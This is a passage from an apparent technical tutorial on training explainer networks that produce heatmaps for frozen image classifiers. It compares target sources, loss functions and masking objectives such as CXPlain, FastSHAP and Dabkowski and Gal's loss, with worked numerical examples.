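Gaze isn't a direct record of the radiologist's reasons either. A person may look at an area for a long time in order to rule something out. And one recording covers the whole reading, which may involve several findings. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, tried to extract a separate target for each finding from recordings with a median of 114 fixations, the points where the eye rests. They checked whether the peak of each target fell inside the region that radiologists had marked for the finding:

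| How the target was made | Peak inside the marked region |
|---|---|
| All fixations, weighted by duration | 40.6% |
| Usual location of the finding, without gaze | 50.4% |
| Fixations around the time the radiologist mentioned the finding | 62.1% |
| Fixations weighted by a trained network | 82.5% |

The unprocessed gaze did worse than a map of where the finding usually occurs in other patients. The best version depended on a network trained on regions marked by radiologists, so it combines two kinds of human judgment. Its average intersection over union with the marked regions was still only 0.358. The comparison involves no classifier, so none of these percentages measures faithfulness to one.

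Targets also depend on who provides them. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compares the gaze of five radiologists on the same 41 chest X-rays. All five spent the most time on the lungs and heart, but the average correlation between their gaze paths was only 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Explainers trained on different radiologists' gaze would learn somewhat different heatmaps for the same classifier.

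Human marks are more useful for judging the classifier than for training its explainer. If a faithful heatmap highlights the cross at the bottom of the X-ray and the doctors have marked the tumour, the disagreement exposes the classifier's mistake. An explainer trained on the doctors' marks would highlight the tumour, which would hide the classifier's mistake.

### The output of a slow attribution method

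A slow attribution method can supply targets that depend on the classifier. In the corner example, occlusion with a blank 2-by-2-pixel patch would need 25 positions. If the corner is a 2-by-2 square, the output changes only when the patch covers it. The resulting target marks the corner, so the faithful heatmap now has an error of 0 and the heatmap of the shape has an error of 0.16.

Such a target still depends on how the method defines importance. If the classifier recognises the corner from any three of its four pixels, covering one pixel at a time never changes the output, and the target is empty. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, by Budding, Eitel and Ritter, compared heatmaps of artificial lesions and found that they varied strongly with both the attribution method and the background, which was either generated noise or slices of brain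 scans. Two explainers could therefore copy their targets perfectly and still explain the same classifier differently.

The target also has to come from the network being explained. *IMPACTX* (2025) trains a system to classify pictures while a decoder learns to reproduce attribution maps from a teacher. Such maps describe the network they were computed on, and the network in training may come to work differently. Watanabe and colleagues computed the targets on the network itself during training, using two variants of the gradient method. The decoder's heatmaps did not come to resemble these targets, possibly because the targets kept changing along with the network. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems.

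The effect of a mismatch between networks depends on how similarly they work. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained an explainer only to match target heatmaps and paired it with separate classifiers for ten sets of pictures. Its heatmaps scored better than random ones on measures of faithfulness in 38 of 40 comparisons. This is a weak test, because an explainer could probably pass it by marking the main object, since most classifiers use at least part of it.

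SMERF uses networks whose reasoning is known, so it can measure how good attribution targets are. Kim and colleagues tested ten attribution methods and counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its total value fell on the objects the network used. When the network relied on a single object, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient method and three others did not. Under the more complex rules, average scores mostly fell below one half. With one exception, no method succeeded in every bucket of any complex rule.

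Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank picture changes into the original, was among the better methods. In the published examples it marks essentially every object, whichever rule the network follows. An explainer could copy these heatmaps almost perfectly without showing whether the network had used the letter or the boxes.

An experimenter can reduce this risk by trying several attribution methods on a classifier whose reasoning is known and using the best one to make the targets. But the result may not carry over to real photographs. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with pictures of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even for networks that relied on a single object.

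## Training against a target heatmap with cross entropy or squared error

Once every training picture has a target heatmap, training an explainer to reproduce the targets is ordinary supervised learning, and the remaining choice is the loss. Two losses can have the same ideal heatmap and still produce different explainers, because the same mistake can lead to a larger correction under one loss than under the other.

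### Three losses and the targets they fit

In the formulas below, N is the number of pixels or regions, t_j is the target value for pixel j, and p_j is the explainer's value for it. Mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σ_j (p_j − t_j)².

Per-pixel binary cross entropy treats every pixel as a separate yes-or-no question:

BCE = −(1/N) Σ_j [t_j ln p_j + (1 − t_j) ln(1 − p_j)].

If the target is 1, only the first term of the cross entropy remains, and if it is 0, only the second. A target of 0.4 weights the first term by 0.4 and the second by 0.6.

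The third option treats the whole heatmap as one probability distribution, with values that sum to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the explainer's distribution is from the target's:

KL = Σ_j t_j ln(t_j / p_j).

It differs from the cross entropy −Σ_j t_j ln p_j by a term that depends only on the target, so both have the same gradients.

The type of target largely determines which loss to use:

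| Target | Last step of the explainer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel marked or unmarked, or given a value from 0 to 1 | Sigmoid at each pixel | Binary cross entropy |
| Values that sum to 1 over the picture | Softmax over all pixels | KL divergence |
| Positive and negative values | None, so any number is possible | Mean squared error |

Signed targets are common, because removing a region can raise a class score as well as lower it. Binary cross entropy doesn't work when the target is negative. With a target of −0.2, the loss falls without limit as the prediction p approaches 0, so training never converges.

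In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) use KL divergence. To make a target, they remove one region at a time and record how much the classifier's loss on the true label rises. They then divide each rise by the sum of all the rises. If the loss is 0.2 for the whole picture and 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 with each of three regions removed, the rises are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the target is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This takes one run of the classifier per region plus one for the whole picture. The method requires only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients.

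Normalising the target discards the size of the effects. Loss rises of 0.009, 0.003 and 0 give the same target as rises 100 times larger, although the classifier hardly depended on any single region. Normalising also fails for regions that count against the true label, because their importance is negative and a probability distribution can't contain negative values. The experimenter has to clip them. If the classifier calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, removing the snow makes "husky" more probable and lowers the loss, so clipping leaves the cause of the mistake out of the target. Measuring the drop in the probability of the classifier's own top class would keep the snow in.

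Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on a classifier that tells gorillas from zebras. They masked the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the classifier's confidence on 100 test pictures. Masking CXPlain's pixels had a significantly larger effect than masking those chosen by the best competitor, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to masked copies of a picture. Schwab and Karlen also thought CXPlain's heatmaps were better focused, because LIME and SHAP marked the wall behind a gorilla as well as the animal. Unlike the masking result, this judgment is not evidence about the classifier, which could well have used the wall if most of the gorilla photographs came from zoos.

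### How strongly each loss corrects a mistake

An explainer with a sigmoid output computes a raw number z for each pixel and converts it to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this function is dp/dz = p(1 − p). For a single pixel, the derivative of binary cross entropy with respect to p is (p − t)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the slope gives

∂BCE/∂z = (p − t)/(p(1 − p)) · p(1 − p) = p − t.

With squared error, nothing cancels:

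∂MSE/∂z = 2(p − t) · p(1 − p).

Suppose the target marks a pixel (t = 1) and the explainer gives it p = 0.01. The gradient with respect to z is −0.99 with cross entropy and about −0.02 with squared error, roughly a fiftyfold difference. If training adjusted z directly with a step size of 1, one step would raise p to 0.026 with cross entropy but only to 0.0102 with squared error. Squared error therefore hardly corrects a confident miss. Its gradient for a marked pixel is strongest at p = 1/3 and weakens as p falls below that, even though the error is growing.

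The weakness comes from combining squared error with the sigmoid. An explainer for signed targets has no sigmoid, so the gradient of squared error is 2(p − t), which is largest for the largest errors. A softmax with KL divergence also avoids the weakness, because its gradient for each pixel is p − t.

### When the targets disagree

The explainer's input doesn't always determine the target. Two radiologists may mark the same scan differently, and a method that relies on random sampling gives a slightly different heatmap each time. Let q be the average target for a pixel over all the cases in which the explainer receives the same input. The expected squared error is

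E[(p − t)²] = (p − q)² + Var(t),

which is smallest when p = q. The expected cross entropy is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative, (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), is also zero at p = q. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, both losses therefore lead to the same heatmap, the average target. KL divergence does the same for normalised targets. Mean absolute error, a common alternative, leads to the median instead, so a pixel that 40% of the targets mark would get 0.

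The average of several good heatmaps may be a poor one. Suppose a picture contains a cat and a dog, and the experimenter picks the class to explain at random without giving it to the explainer. Half the targets mark the cat and half mark the dog, so the output with the lowest average loss is 0.5 on both animals, which is wrong for either class. Adding the class label as an input would solve this. Smaller disagreements between targets blur the outlines, because if the edge of the marked area shifts by a few pixels from one target to the next, the average fades from 1 to 0 across those pixels.

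Disagreement between targets also keeps the loss above zero. In the example with the cat and the dog, a perfectly trained explainer still has a squared error of 0.25 and a cross entropy of 0.69 at every pixel of the two animals. With fractional targets, cross entropy stays above zero even when the targets agree. If the target for a pixel is 0.4 and the explainer predicts exactly 0.4, the squared error is 0 but the cross entropy is 0.67.

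### When few pixels are marked

Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels and its target marks 100 of them. An untrained explainer that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an average squared error of 0.25 per pixel and an average cross entropy of 0.69. If it learns to output 0.01 everywhere for every picture, these fall to 0.0099 and 0.056. Both losses have then fallen by more than 90%, even though the explainer hasn't learned which pixels are marked.

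Training tends to pass through this state because lowering all the outputs together is the quickest way to reduce the loss at first. Squared error with a sigmoid is also weakest here, because each marked pixel has an output of 0.01 and therefore a gradient of only 0.02. The explainer may take a long time to start marking anything.

One remedy is to multiply the cross entropy of the marked pixels by a weight w. With w = 99, the marked and unmarked pixels in this example have equal total weight. But the weight also changes the best output from q to

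wq / (wq + 1 − q).

A pixel marked in only 10% of the targets would then get an output of 0.92, so the heatmap exaggerates weak evidence. The experimenter can correct this after training by converting each output p back to the fraction q = p/(p + w(1 − p)).

Another remedy is to measure overlap. The Dice loss is 1 − 2Σpt/(Σp + Σt), with sums over all pixels. The constant output of 0.01 scores 0.99 on it, close to the worst possible value of 1. However, the Dice loss favours all-or-nothing heatmaps. Suppose two regions are the same size, and the targets mark the left one 80% of the time and the right one the other 20%. The best heatmap marks the left region fully and leaves the right one blank. If the split is 60% to 40%, the best heatmap marks both fully. Neither heatmap's values show how often the targets marked each region.

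Normalising the heatmaps largely prevents the explainer from getting a low loss by ignoring the picture. If the target spreads its total of 1 evenly over 100 marked pixels out of 10,000, a constant heatmap has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, while a perfect copy of the target has 0.

A useful baseline for any of these losses is a fixed heatmap that averages all training targets at each position. An explainer that does no better than this baseline has learned where targets usually are, but nothing about the individual picture.

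### Loss comparisons from gaze prediction

Some of the clearest comparisons between these losses come from an older problem, predicting where people look in a picture. The targets are smoothed maps of eye fixations or, in the large SALICON dataset, of mouse activity used as a substitute. As with an explainer, the networks are trained to reproduce a target map, but there is no classifier to explain, so these experiments can't show which loss gives more faithful heatmaps.

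*SalGAN* (Pan, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2018) compares the two losses on a network with a sigmoid output. Switching from squared error to binary cross entropy raised the correlation with the target maps from 0.708 to 0.772, and normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) from 1.680 to 2.562. NSS is the average predicted value at the places people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to treat the task as many yes-or-no questions than as regression, even though the targets aren't binary. Both losses have the same optimum, so cross entropy probably does better because squared error gives a weak gradient at pixels the network wrongly leaves dark. Pan and colleagues also associate squared error with blurred contours, but cross entropy should blur them too wherever the targets disagree.

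They then added an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell predicted maps from real ones and the first learns to fool it. The correlation rose from 0.772 to 0.786, while NSS fell slightly, from 2.580 to 2.560. In a frozen-classifier experiment, this loss would favour heatmaps that look realistic for the picture, even if they are wrong about the classifier.

Jetley, Murray and Vig (2016), in *End-to-End Saliency Mapping via Probability Distribution Prediction*, normalise each map to sum to 1. They reason that attention is competitive, because people look at some places at the expense of others. Pan and colleagues reject this approach because people may look at more than one pixel. Jetley and colleagues compared seven losses on SALICON, including these four:

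| Loss | Correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.667 | 2.108 |
| Huber loss | 0.684 | 2.177 |
| KL divergence | 0.724 | 2.371 |
| Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(pt) | 0.740 | 2.419 |

The Huber loss is half the squared error for differences up to 1 and grows more slowly beyond that. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so on normalised maps the Huber loss is always half the squared error. The gap between the first two rows therefore probably comes from the effective step size or from chance. The gap between the last two rows is no larger, so it is weak evidence that the Bhattacharyya distance is better than KL divergence. The advantage of KL divergence over squared error is more credible because it is more than three times as large in correlation.

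Jetley and colleagues think the two best losses do well because they are robust to stray fixations. This is doubtful for KL divergence, which grows without limit as the probability the network assigns to a pixel where someone looked approaches zero. A simpler explanation is that, with a softmax, the gradient of squared error at a pixel is proportional to the pixel's predicted probability p, which is tiny when thousands of pixels share a total of 1.

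How they normalise the targets also matters. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and then apply a softmax, so the highest value in a target is only about 2.7 times the lowest. In a 10-by-10-pixel picture with four marked pixels, this gives the marked pixels a combined 10% of the total. Dividing by the sum, as Schwab and Karlen do, would give them 100%.

### Learning from noisy targets

The explainer learns the average target, so it can learn from individually poor targets as long as their errors cancel out. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make targets with less computation, mostly for Shapley values. The Shapley value of a region is its average effect on the class score when it is added to different sets of other regions. A picture with 196 regions has about 10⁵⁹ such sets, so programs estimate the values from a random sample of them.

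Covert and colleagues divide the error of such estimates into bias, which remains after averaging many estimates for the same picture, and variance, which is the random part. If the bias is zero, the squared error on noisy targets equals the squared error on exact targets plus a constant, so variance slows training but doesn't change what the explainer eventually learns. Bias does change what the explainer learns, and training on more data doesn't correct this.

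They tested this on a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to handle missing regions, using about 9,500 training pictures in ten classes. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, produced one noisy target per picture from 512 masked copies. To measure accuracy, they used estimates from a million masked copies of each of 100 pictures in place of the exact values. The trained explainer's heatmaps were about as accurate as KernelSHAP's estimates from 20,000 copies per picture, roughly 40 times as many as each training target used.

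Training itself took little computation. Fifty passes through the data took as much as classifying about 183 more masked copies of each picture. For the same total computation, the explainer was more accurate than KernelSHAP, even on a dataset of only 250 pictures.

An explainer trained for too long could memorise the noise in its targets. Covert and colleagues chose the version with the lowest loss on separate pictures, whose targets were equally noisy. This works because the noise adds the same expected amount to every version's loss.

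The results also show that the most accurate targets aren't always the best to learn from. An estimator called SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three tested, but it is biased. For example, targets with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01 have a total error of 0.02, half that of unbiased targets with a variance of 0.04. But with enough training, the explainer's error approaches 0 when trained on the unbiased targets and 0.01 when trained on the biased ones.

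In the experiment, the explainer trained on SGD-Shapley was less accurate than its own targets on all four measures. Bias, which Covert and colleagues give as the reason, can't be the whole explanation. If the explainer had learned the average target, its squared error would equal the squared bias, which can't exceed the targets' total squared error. The explainer must therefore also have failed to learn the average target.

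*Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that an explainer for text classifiers learned efficiently from 10% of the training data. Its word scores were more faithful than those of KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those of methods that require more computation.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average only for the quantity it estimates, such as the Shapley value. Averaging can't correct a method that consistently marks the wrong objects, as Integrated Gradients often did on networks whose reasoning was known.

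### Large and small attributions

Squared error gives the most weight to pictures with large target values. If one picture's target values are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to the loss.

This affected Covert and colleagues' explainers for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which are like Shapley values but weight all sets of regions equally. Both methods gave small values for most pictures and very large ones for a few. The explainers had a lower squared error than their noisy targets, but they ranked the regions within each picture less accurately. An explainer can get this combination of results by learning the few large heatmaps and outputting nearly zero for the rest. Rescaling every target to the same overall size improved the rankings, though for LIME only when the targets were fairly noisy. It also introduces a bias, because the program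 calculates the size from the noisy values.

Shapley values are less prone to this problem. For each picture, they add up to the class score for the whole picture minus the score with everything removed, which keeps their scale more consistent.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* trains an explainer to maximise the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of 32 random removals per example. Multiplying all the scores for a picture by ten doesn't change the loss, so no picture dominates because of its scale. But the explainer also doesn't learn from this loss how heavily the model relied on the picture.

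The explainer's inputs are the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each part of the picture as it produces text. For each region, the explainer takes the average attention in every layer and attention head and multiplies each average by a learned weight. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the explainer has only 1,152 learned weights. Training used 2,000 examples and took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

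On Qwen3-VL, the explainer scored 0.72 for predicting the effects of removing regions, against 0.71 for the best of the slower methods, 0.40 for plain average attention and 0.31 for random scores. It took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, while the best slower method took 2.6 seconds. These results are for whole regions. The system uses DINOv3's attention map to spread each region's score over smaller patches, so the finest detail doesn't come from any measured effect.

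### Pictures on which the explainer fails

An explainer with a low average loss can still make large errors on individual inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example in which a language model classified a lukewarm pizza review as negative. The slow attribution method marked "not amazing". The trained explainer marked "Better than" instead, with a squared error of 0.31.

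Two proposed checks detect such cases without running the slow method. One trains several explainers from different random starting points and measures how much their heatmaps vary. The other trains a separate network to predict the explainer's squared error for each input. When the predicted error is high, the system calculates a new estimate by random sampling and mixes it with the explainer's output. In the pizza example, this reduced the squared error to 0.07.

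Mixing the explainer's output with a new estimate can be better than replacing it. Suppose the explainer has a squared error of 0.3 on a difficult input, the new estimate has 0.1, and their errors are uncorrelated. A mixture of 25% explainer output and 75% new estimate has a squared error of 0.075, lower than either.

Schwab and Karlen also measure disagreement, but they train each explainer on a different random resample of the training images. On handwritten digits, disagreement among just five explainers correlated with their error in ranking the most important pixels, and the correlation was stronger with more explainers.

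Both kinds of warning can be wrong. Explainers trained on targets with the same bias can produce the same wrong heatmap. A network that predicts the error has to learn from noisy estimates, because exact ones take too much computation. It will therefore also flag inputs for which the explainer is right but the estimates are noisy.

### The limits of a low loss

None of the three loss formulas includes the classifier. Once the targets exist, the experimenter could delete the classifier and still get the same explainer, unless the explainer takes the classifier's activations as input. A low loss therefore shows that the explainer can reproduce the targets, but not that it learned how the classifier works, because any other way of predicting the targets lowers the loss just as well.

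Suppose the pictures contain a 12-pixel shape and a 4-pixel coloured corner, as in the earlier example, but a different classifier uses the shape in 95% of them and the corner in the other 5%. Suppose also that the targets are exactly right. An explainer that always marks the shape has a squared error of 0 when the classifier used the shape and 0.16 when it used the corner, for an average of 0.008. An empty heatmap averages 0.116. The explainer has removed 93% of that error through the shortcut of learning to find shapes, but it is wrong on every picture in which the classifier used the corner.

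Testing on new pictures with the same mix would give the same low average loss. The experimenter can look for this failure by calculating the loss separately for the pictures with the most unusual targets. Here those are the pictures for which the classifier relies on the corner. The explainer's error on them would be 0.16, compared with 0.04 for an empty heatmap.

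## Training without a target by scoring masked images

The second way to train an explainer needs no target heatmap, because the loss depends on how the frozen classifier scores the masked images. The experimenter has to decide how a good mask should affect those scores, and that decision largely determines what the explainer marks.

### Sufficient and destroying regions

The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of a picture from which the classifier can still recognise the class with confidence. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal stops it from doing so. Dabkowski and Gal define both terms and illustrate them with a picture of seals. The sufficient region shows a single seal, with part of its face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is more than 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger, because the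 classifier can still recognise seals if one face is left.

The sufficient region isn't always the smaller one. Suppose again that each picture contains a 12-pixel shape and a 4-pixel coloured corner, and treat each of them as a unit:

| How the classifier works | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | Corner (4 pixels) | Both (16 pixels) |
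| It needs both features | Both (16 pixels) | Corner (4 pixels) |

A loss that targets only one kind of region leaves out the shape for one of these classifiers, although both use it. Dabkowski and Gal therefore look for a mask whose region is enough for the classifier's prediction when kept and destroys that prediction when removed. For either classifier, such a mask has to contain both features. The resulting heatmaps are more complete but identical, so they no longer show that only one of the classifiers needs the shape.

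### Dabkowski and Gal's four terms

For a picture X, a mask M and a class c, the loss is

L(M) = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − ln f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄.

Here f_c is the classifier's probability for the class. Φ keeps the marked parts of the picture and fills the rest from a second image, which is a heavily blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. Varying the fill makes it harder for the explainer to exploit any one kind. TV is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is low for smooth masks. AV is the average mask value.

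For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal set λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. The two classifier terms then have these values:

| Probability of the class | Cost if this is the masked-in image | Cost if this is the masked-out image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.06 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.63 |

The exponent of 0.3 keeps the gradient from shrinking much when the class probability for the masked-out image is already low. The derivative of the last term with respect to the raw class score is 1.5 p^0.3 (1 − p), which is 0.61 at a probability of 0.5 and still 0.58 at 0.05. Without the exponent, it would fall from 1.25 to 0.24, and training would do little to make the explainer remove the last traces of the object.

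The classifier terms can't be the whole loss, because they can favor a mask that covers the entire picture. For a picture of a dog, a mask of only the head might give probabilities of 0.9 for the masked-in image and 0.5 for the masked-out one, and the terms would then sum to 4.17. A mask of the whole dog might give 0.9 and 0.05, for a sum of 2.14. A mask of the entire picture leaves the masked-in image unchanged and removes everything from the masked-out one, so it might give 0.95 and 0.001, for a sum of only 0.68.

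The penalty on the average mask value has to keep the explainer from marking the whole image, but it is too weak to do so with the published settings. The average is at most 1, so marking everything adds no more than 0.001 to the loss. A completely filled mask also has no edges, so the smoothness term is zero. Since the published masks follow the outlines of objects, the program probably scales these terms differently from the formula, for instance by summing the mask values instead of averaging them. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula will probably need to retune the weights.

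Dabkowski and Gal trained each explainer on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. The explainer for GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 36.9%. The error was 46.3% for a central box covering half of every picture, and 34.3% for a different network trained on boxes that people drew. The central box beat two of the earlier attribution methods because many ImageNet pictures have one large object in the middle.

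They also propose a score that involves the classifier. To compute it, they crop the picture to the tightest rectangle around the heatmap and run the classifier on the crop. The score is ln a − ln p, where a is the crop's share of the picture, or 0.05 if that is larger, and p is the probability the classifier gives the class. Lower is better.

| Crop | Score |
|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |
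| Trained explainer | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop, a gradient-like method | 0.415 |
| Plain gradient | 0.451 |
| Central box | 0.645 |
| Whole picture | 1.366 |

A crop has no mask edges or filling, so the score doesn't simply repeat the training loss. But the score depends heavily on the crop's size. Halving the area improves it by 0.69 if the probability stays the same. This effect accounts for nearly all of the central box's lead over the whole picture. Boxes drawn without reference to any classifier also score best, so a good score may only mean that the explainer has found the object.

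### Stalder and colleagues' loss

The loss in Stalder and colleagues' experiment also has four terms, but nearly all of them work differently:

L = L_c + λ_e L_e + λ_a L_a + λ_tv L_tv.

The first term, L_c, is the binary cross entropy between the labels and the classifier's output for the masked-in image, averaged over all classes. The photographs often contain several kinds of object, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. If the masked-in image of a cat gets a probability of 0.3 for "dog", the dog class contributes 0.36 to the sum before averaging.

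The second term applies to the masked-out image, whose class probabilities p̃ should be as even as possible:

L_e = (1/C) Σ_c p̃_c ln p̃_c.

With C = 20 classes and probabilities that sum to 1, the entropy term is −0.15 when all the classes are equally likely and 0 when the classifier is certain of one. Suppose that removing a cat leaves a sofa, and the classifier now gives "cat" a probability of 0.01 and "sofa" 0.9. Dabkowski and Gal's last term would fall to 1.26 because "cat" has become improbable. The entropy term would still be high, so the explainer would have to mark the sofa too, even if it had nothing to do with "cat". The entropy term therefore favours complete removal over a precise answer for one class. It gave a lower localisation error when Phang and colleagues compared the two kinds of term, but localisation error measures agreement with boxes drawn by people.

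Human labels define the correct answer in L_c, partly because using the classifier's predictions would require a threshold for deciding which classes count as present. Suppose a picture contains a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1. With the label as the target, the loss is 2.30 if the masked image also gets 0.1, and 0.11 if the mask raises the probability to 0.9. With the classifier's own output of 0.1 as the target, the losses would be 0.33 and 2.08. The labels therefore train the explainer to find a mask that raises the probability of "cat". The resulting heatmap shows what could have led the classifier to predict "cat", not why it failed to. L_c makes the outputs for the masked and unmasked pictures agree only where the classifier is right, although Stalder and colleagues describe this agreement without that restriction.

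The area term has three parts. The first is the average value of the merged mask for the classes in the picture, and the second is the average value of a merged mask for all the other classes. The third sets a minimum and a maximum area for the mask of each class present. The program sorts the mask's values from highest to lowest, then penalises values below 1 within the minimum area and values above 0 beyond the maximum. For example, a mask of ten pixels with a minimum of 20% and a maximum of 50% might have sorted values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and then zeros. The first two values fall short of 1 by a total of 0.3, and the sixth exceeds 0 by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

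The lower limit prevents empty masks, but it is only appropriate when the evidence covers at least a certain area. If the minimum were 10% of a 100-pixel picture, an explainer for the classifier that uses only the 4-pixel corner would have to mark six irrelevant pixels or incur a penalty. The loss also penalizes an empty mask when the classifier did not detect the labelled object at all.

The smoothness term sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas Dabkowski and Gal sum the squared differences. An edge that rises from 0 to 1 in a single step adds 1 to the term under either rule. If the same rise is spread over ten equal steps, it still adds 1 with absolute differences but only 0.1 with squares, so only the squared version favours blurred edges.

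Stalder and colleagues compared their masks with hand-drawn outlines for 210 pictures from VOC-2007 and 1,000 from COCO-2014, a larger collection of everyday scenes. Pixel accuracy measures how closely the mask's values match the outline over the whole picture. Both measures are percentages, and the best competing method differs from row to row.

| Pictures and classifier | Accuracy: explainer | Best rival | Empty mask | Intersection over union: explainer | Best rival | Full mask |
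|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC-2007, VGG-16 | 74.6 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 33.7 |
| VOC-2007, ResNet-50 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| COCO-2014, VGG-16 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| COCO-2014, ResNet-50 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 30.8 | 29.6 |

The explainer clearly has the best accuracy on VOC-2007. On COCO-2014, an empty mask is more accurate than any of the methods, because objects cover less than a third of the average picture. For ResNet-50, the explainer also scores lower than a completely filled mask on intersection over union. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that ResNet-50 was harder to explain on COCO-2014, even though it was about as accurate as VGG-16. In every case, the best rival on intersection over union is the same architecture trained with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, which produces larger masks.

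The stronger evidence for the newer loss comes from the classifier's responses to the masked-in images. With the mask for the right class, the average probability for pictures of cars fell only from 70.5% to 62.9%, compared with 50.2% for Grad-CAM's masks. With a mask for the wrong class, the probability was no higher than 8.9% for any of the five classes tested. For people, the right mask raised the average slightly, from 69.4% to 71.0%.

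### FastSHAP

Both of these losses use the classifier to score masks that the explainer chooses. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) instead draws masks at random and trains the explainer to predict their effects on the classifier's output. The trained explainer estimates Shapley values, and none have to be computed in advance with a slow method.

Let v(S) be the classifier's output for a class when only the regions in the set S are visible, and let φ_i be the explainer's value for region i. The loss for one random set is

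[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i]².

The values of the visible regions should add up to the change in output that those regions cause. Because regions interact, usually no heatmap can achieve this for every set, so the best heatmap depends on how often each set is drawn. For d regions, the program picks a set size k with probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), then picks uniformly among the sets of that size. If the values of all regions must also add up to the difference between the outputs for the whole picture and a blank one, the heatmap with the lowest expected loss consists of exactly the Shapley values.

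An example with two regions shows this. Suppose the output is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only the first region, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first region adds 0.4 when the second is hidden and 0.6 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The second adds 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3. Minimizing the loss gives the same values without computing these averages. The loss penalizes φ₁ for differing from 0.4 and φ₂ for differing from 0.2, while the two must add up to 0.8. It is smallest when both are raised by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.3.

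Adding an equal share of any shortfall to each region's value makes the explainer's output meet the condition on the total. If it outputs 0.45 and 0.25 for two regions, the total is 0.1 too low, so each value rises by 0.05.

The heatmap never multiplies the picture, so the explainer can't draw a pattern into it that confuses the classifier. Gradients don't have to pass through the classifier either, because each v(S) is a number that the explainer has to predict. The method can therefore explain a model that has no gradients. However, the classifier has to give sensible outputs for pictures with randomly masked regions, which may require a surrogate classifier. With 196 regions, the program draws sets of a single region about 49 times as often as sets of 98, so nearly blank pictures are common.

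*GRAIL* compares an exact method with a faster, trained one. The exact version computes values related to Shapley values for stretches of a heart recording and takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained with the FastSHAP loss was about a thousand times faster, but its faithfulness, measured as the rank correlation between a region's importance and the effect of removing it, was 0.556, compared with 0.872 for the exact version. The paper describes the fast version as tracking the exact one on real data, but this is a considerable loss.

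### Learning a ranking

A common way to evaluate a heatmap is to use it to rank pixels by importance. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and averages the class probability over all the steps. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order and takes the same average. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a picture has four regions and the classifier uses only one of them, giving a probability of 0.9 when that region is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. If the heatmap ranks that region first, the deletion score is 0.1 and the insertion score is 0.9. If it ranks the region last, the probabilities during deletion are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so the deletion score is their average, 0.7, and the insertion score is 0.3.

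Schinagl and colleagues train on these scores directly by minimising deletion minus insertion. The scores depend on sorting the heatmap's values, and a small change in the heatmap usually leaves the order unchanged, so the scores stay the same and there is no gradient to learn from. To get a gradient, they replace the strict order with a soft one in four steps.

1. The program averages the heatmap over a grid of N regions, which gives each region i a score a_i.
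2. It compares each score with N evenly spaced values p_j, from 1 for the first rank down to 1/N for the last. The closeness of region i to rank j is −(a_i − p_j)². During training, the program adds random noise so that the explainer tries out different orders.
3. It divides the results by a temperature τ, exponentiates them, and rescales the rows and columns of the table in turn until each sums to 1. Every region now has a share in every rank.
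4. The soft mask for the top k regions is the sum of each region's shares in the first k ranks.

With two regions that score 0.9 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 and no noise, the first region gets 56% of the first rank and the second gets 44%, so the mask for the top region is nearly an even mixture of both. If the scores were 5 apart instead of 0.5, the first region would get 92%. Training favours clearly separated scores because a mask that removes the important region changes the classifier's output more sharply than one that fades the whole picture a little.

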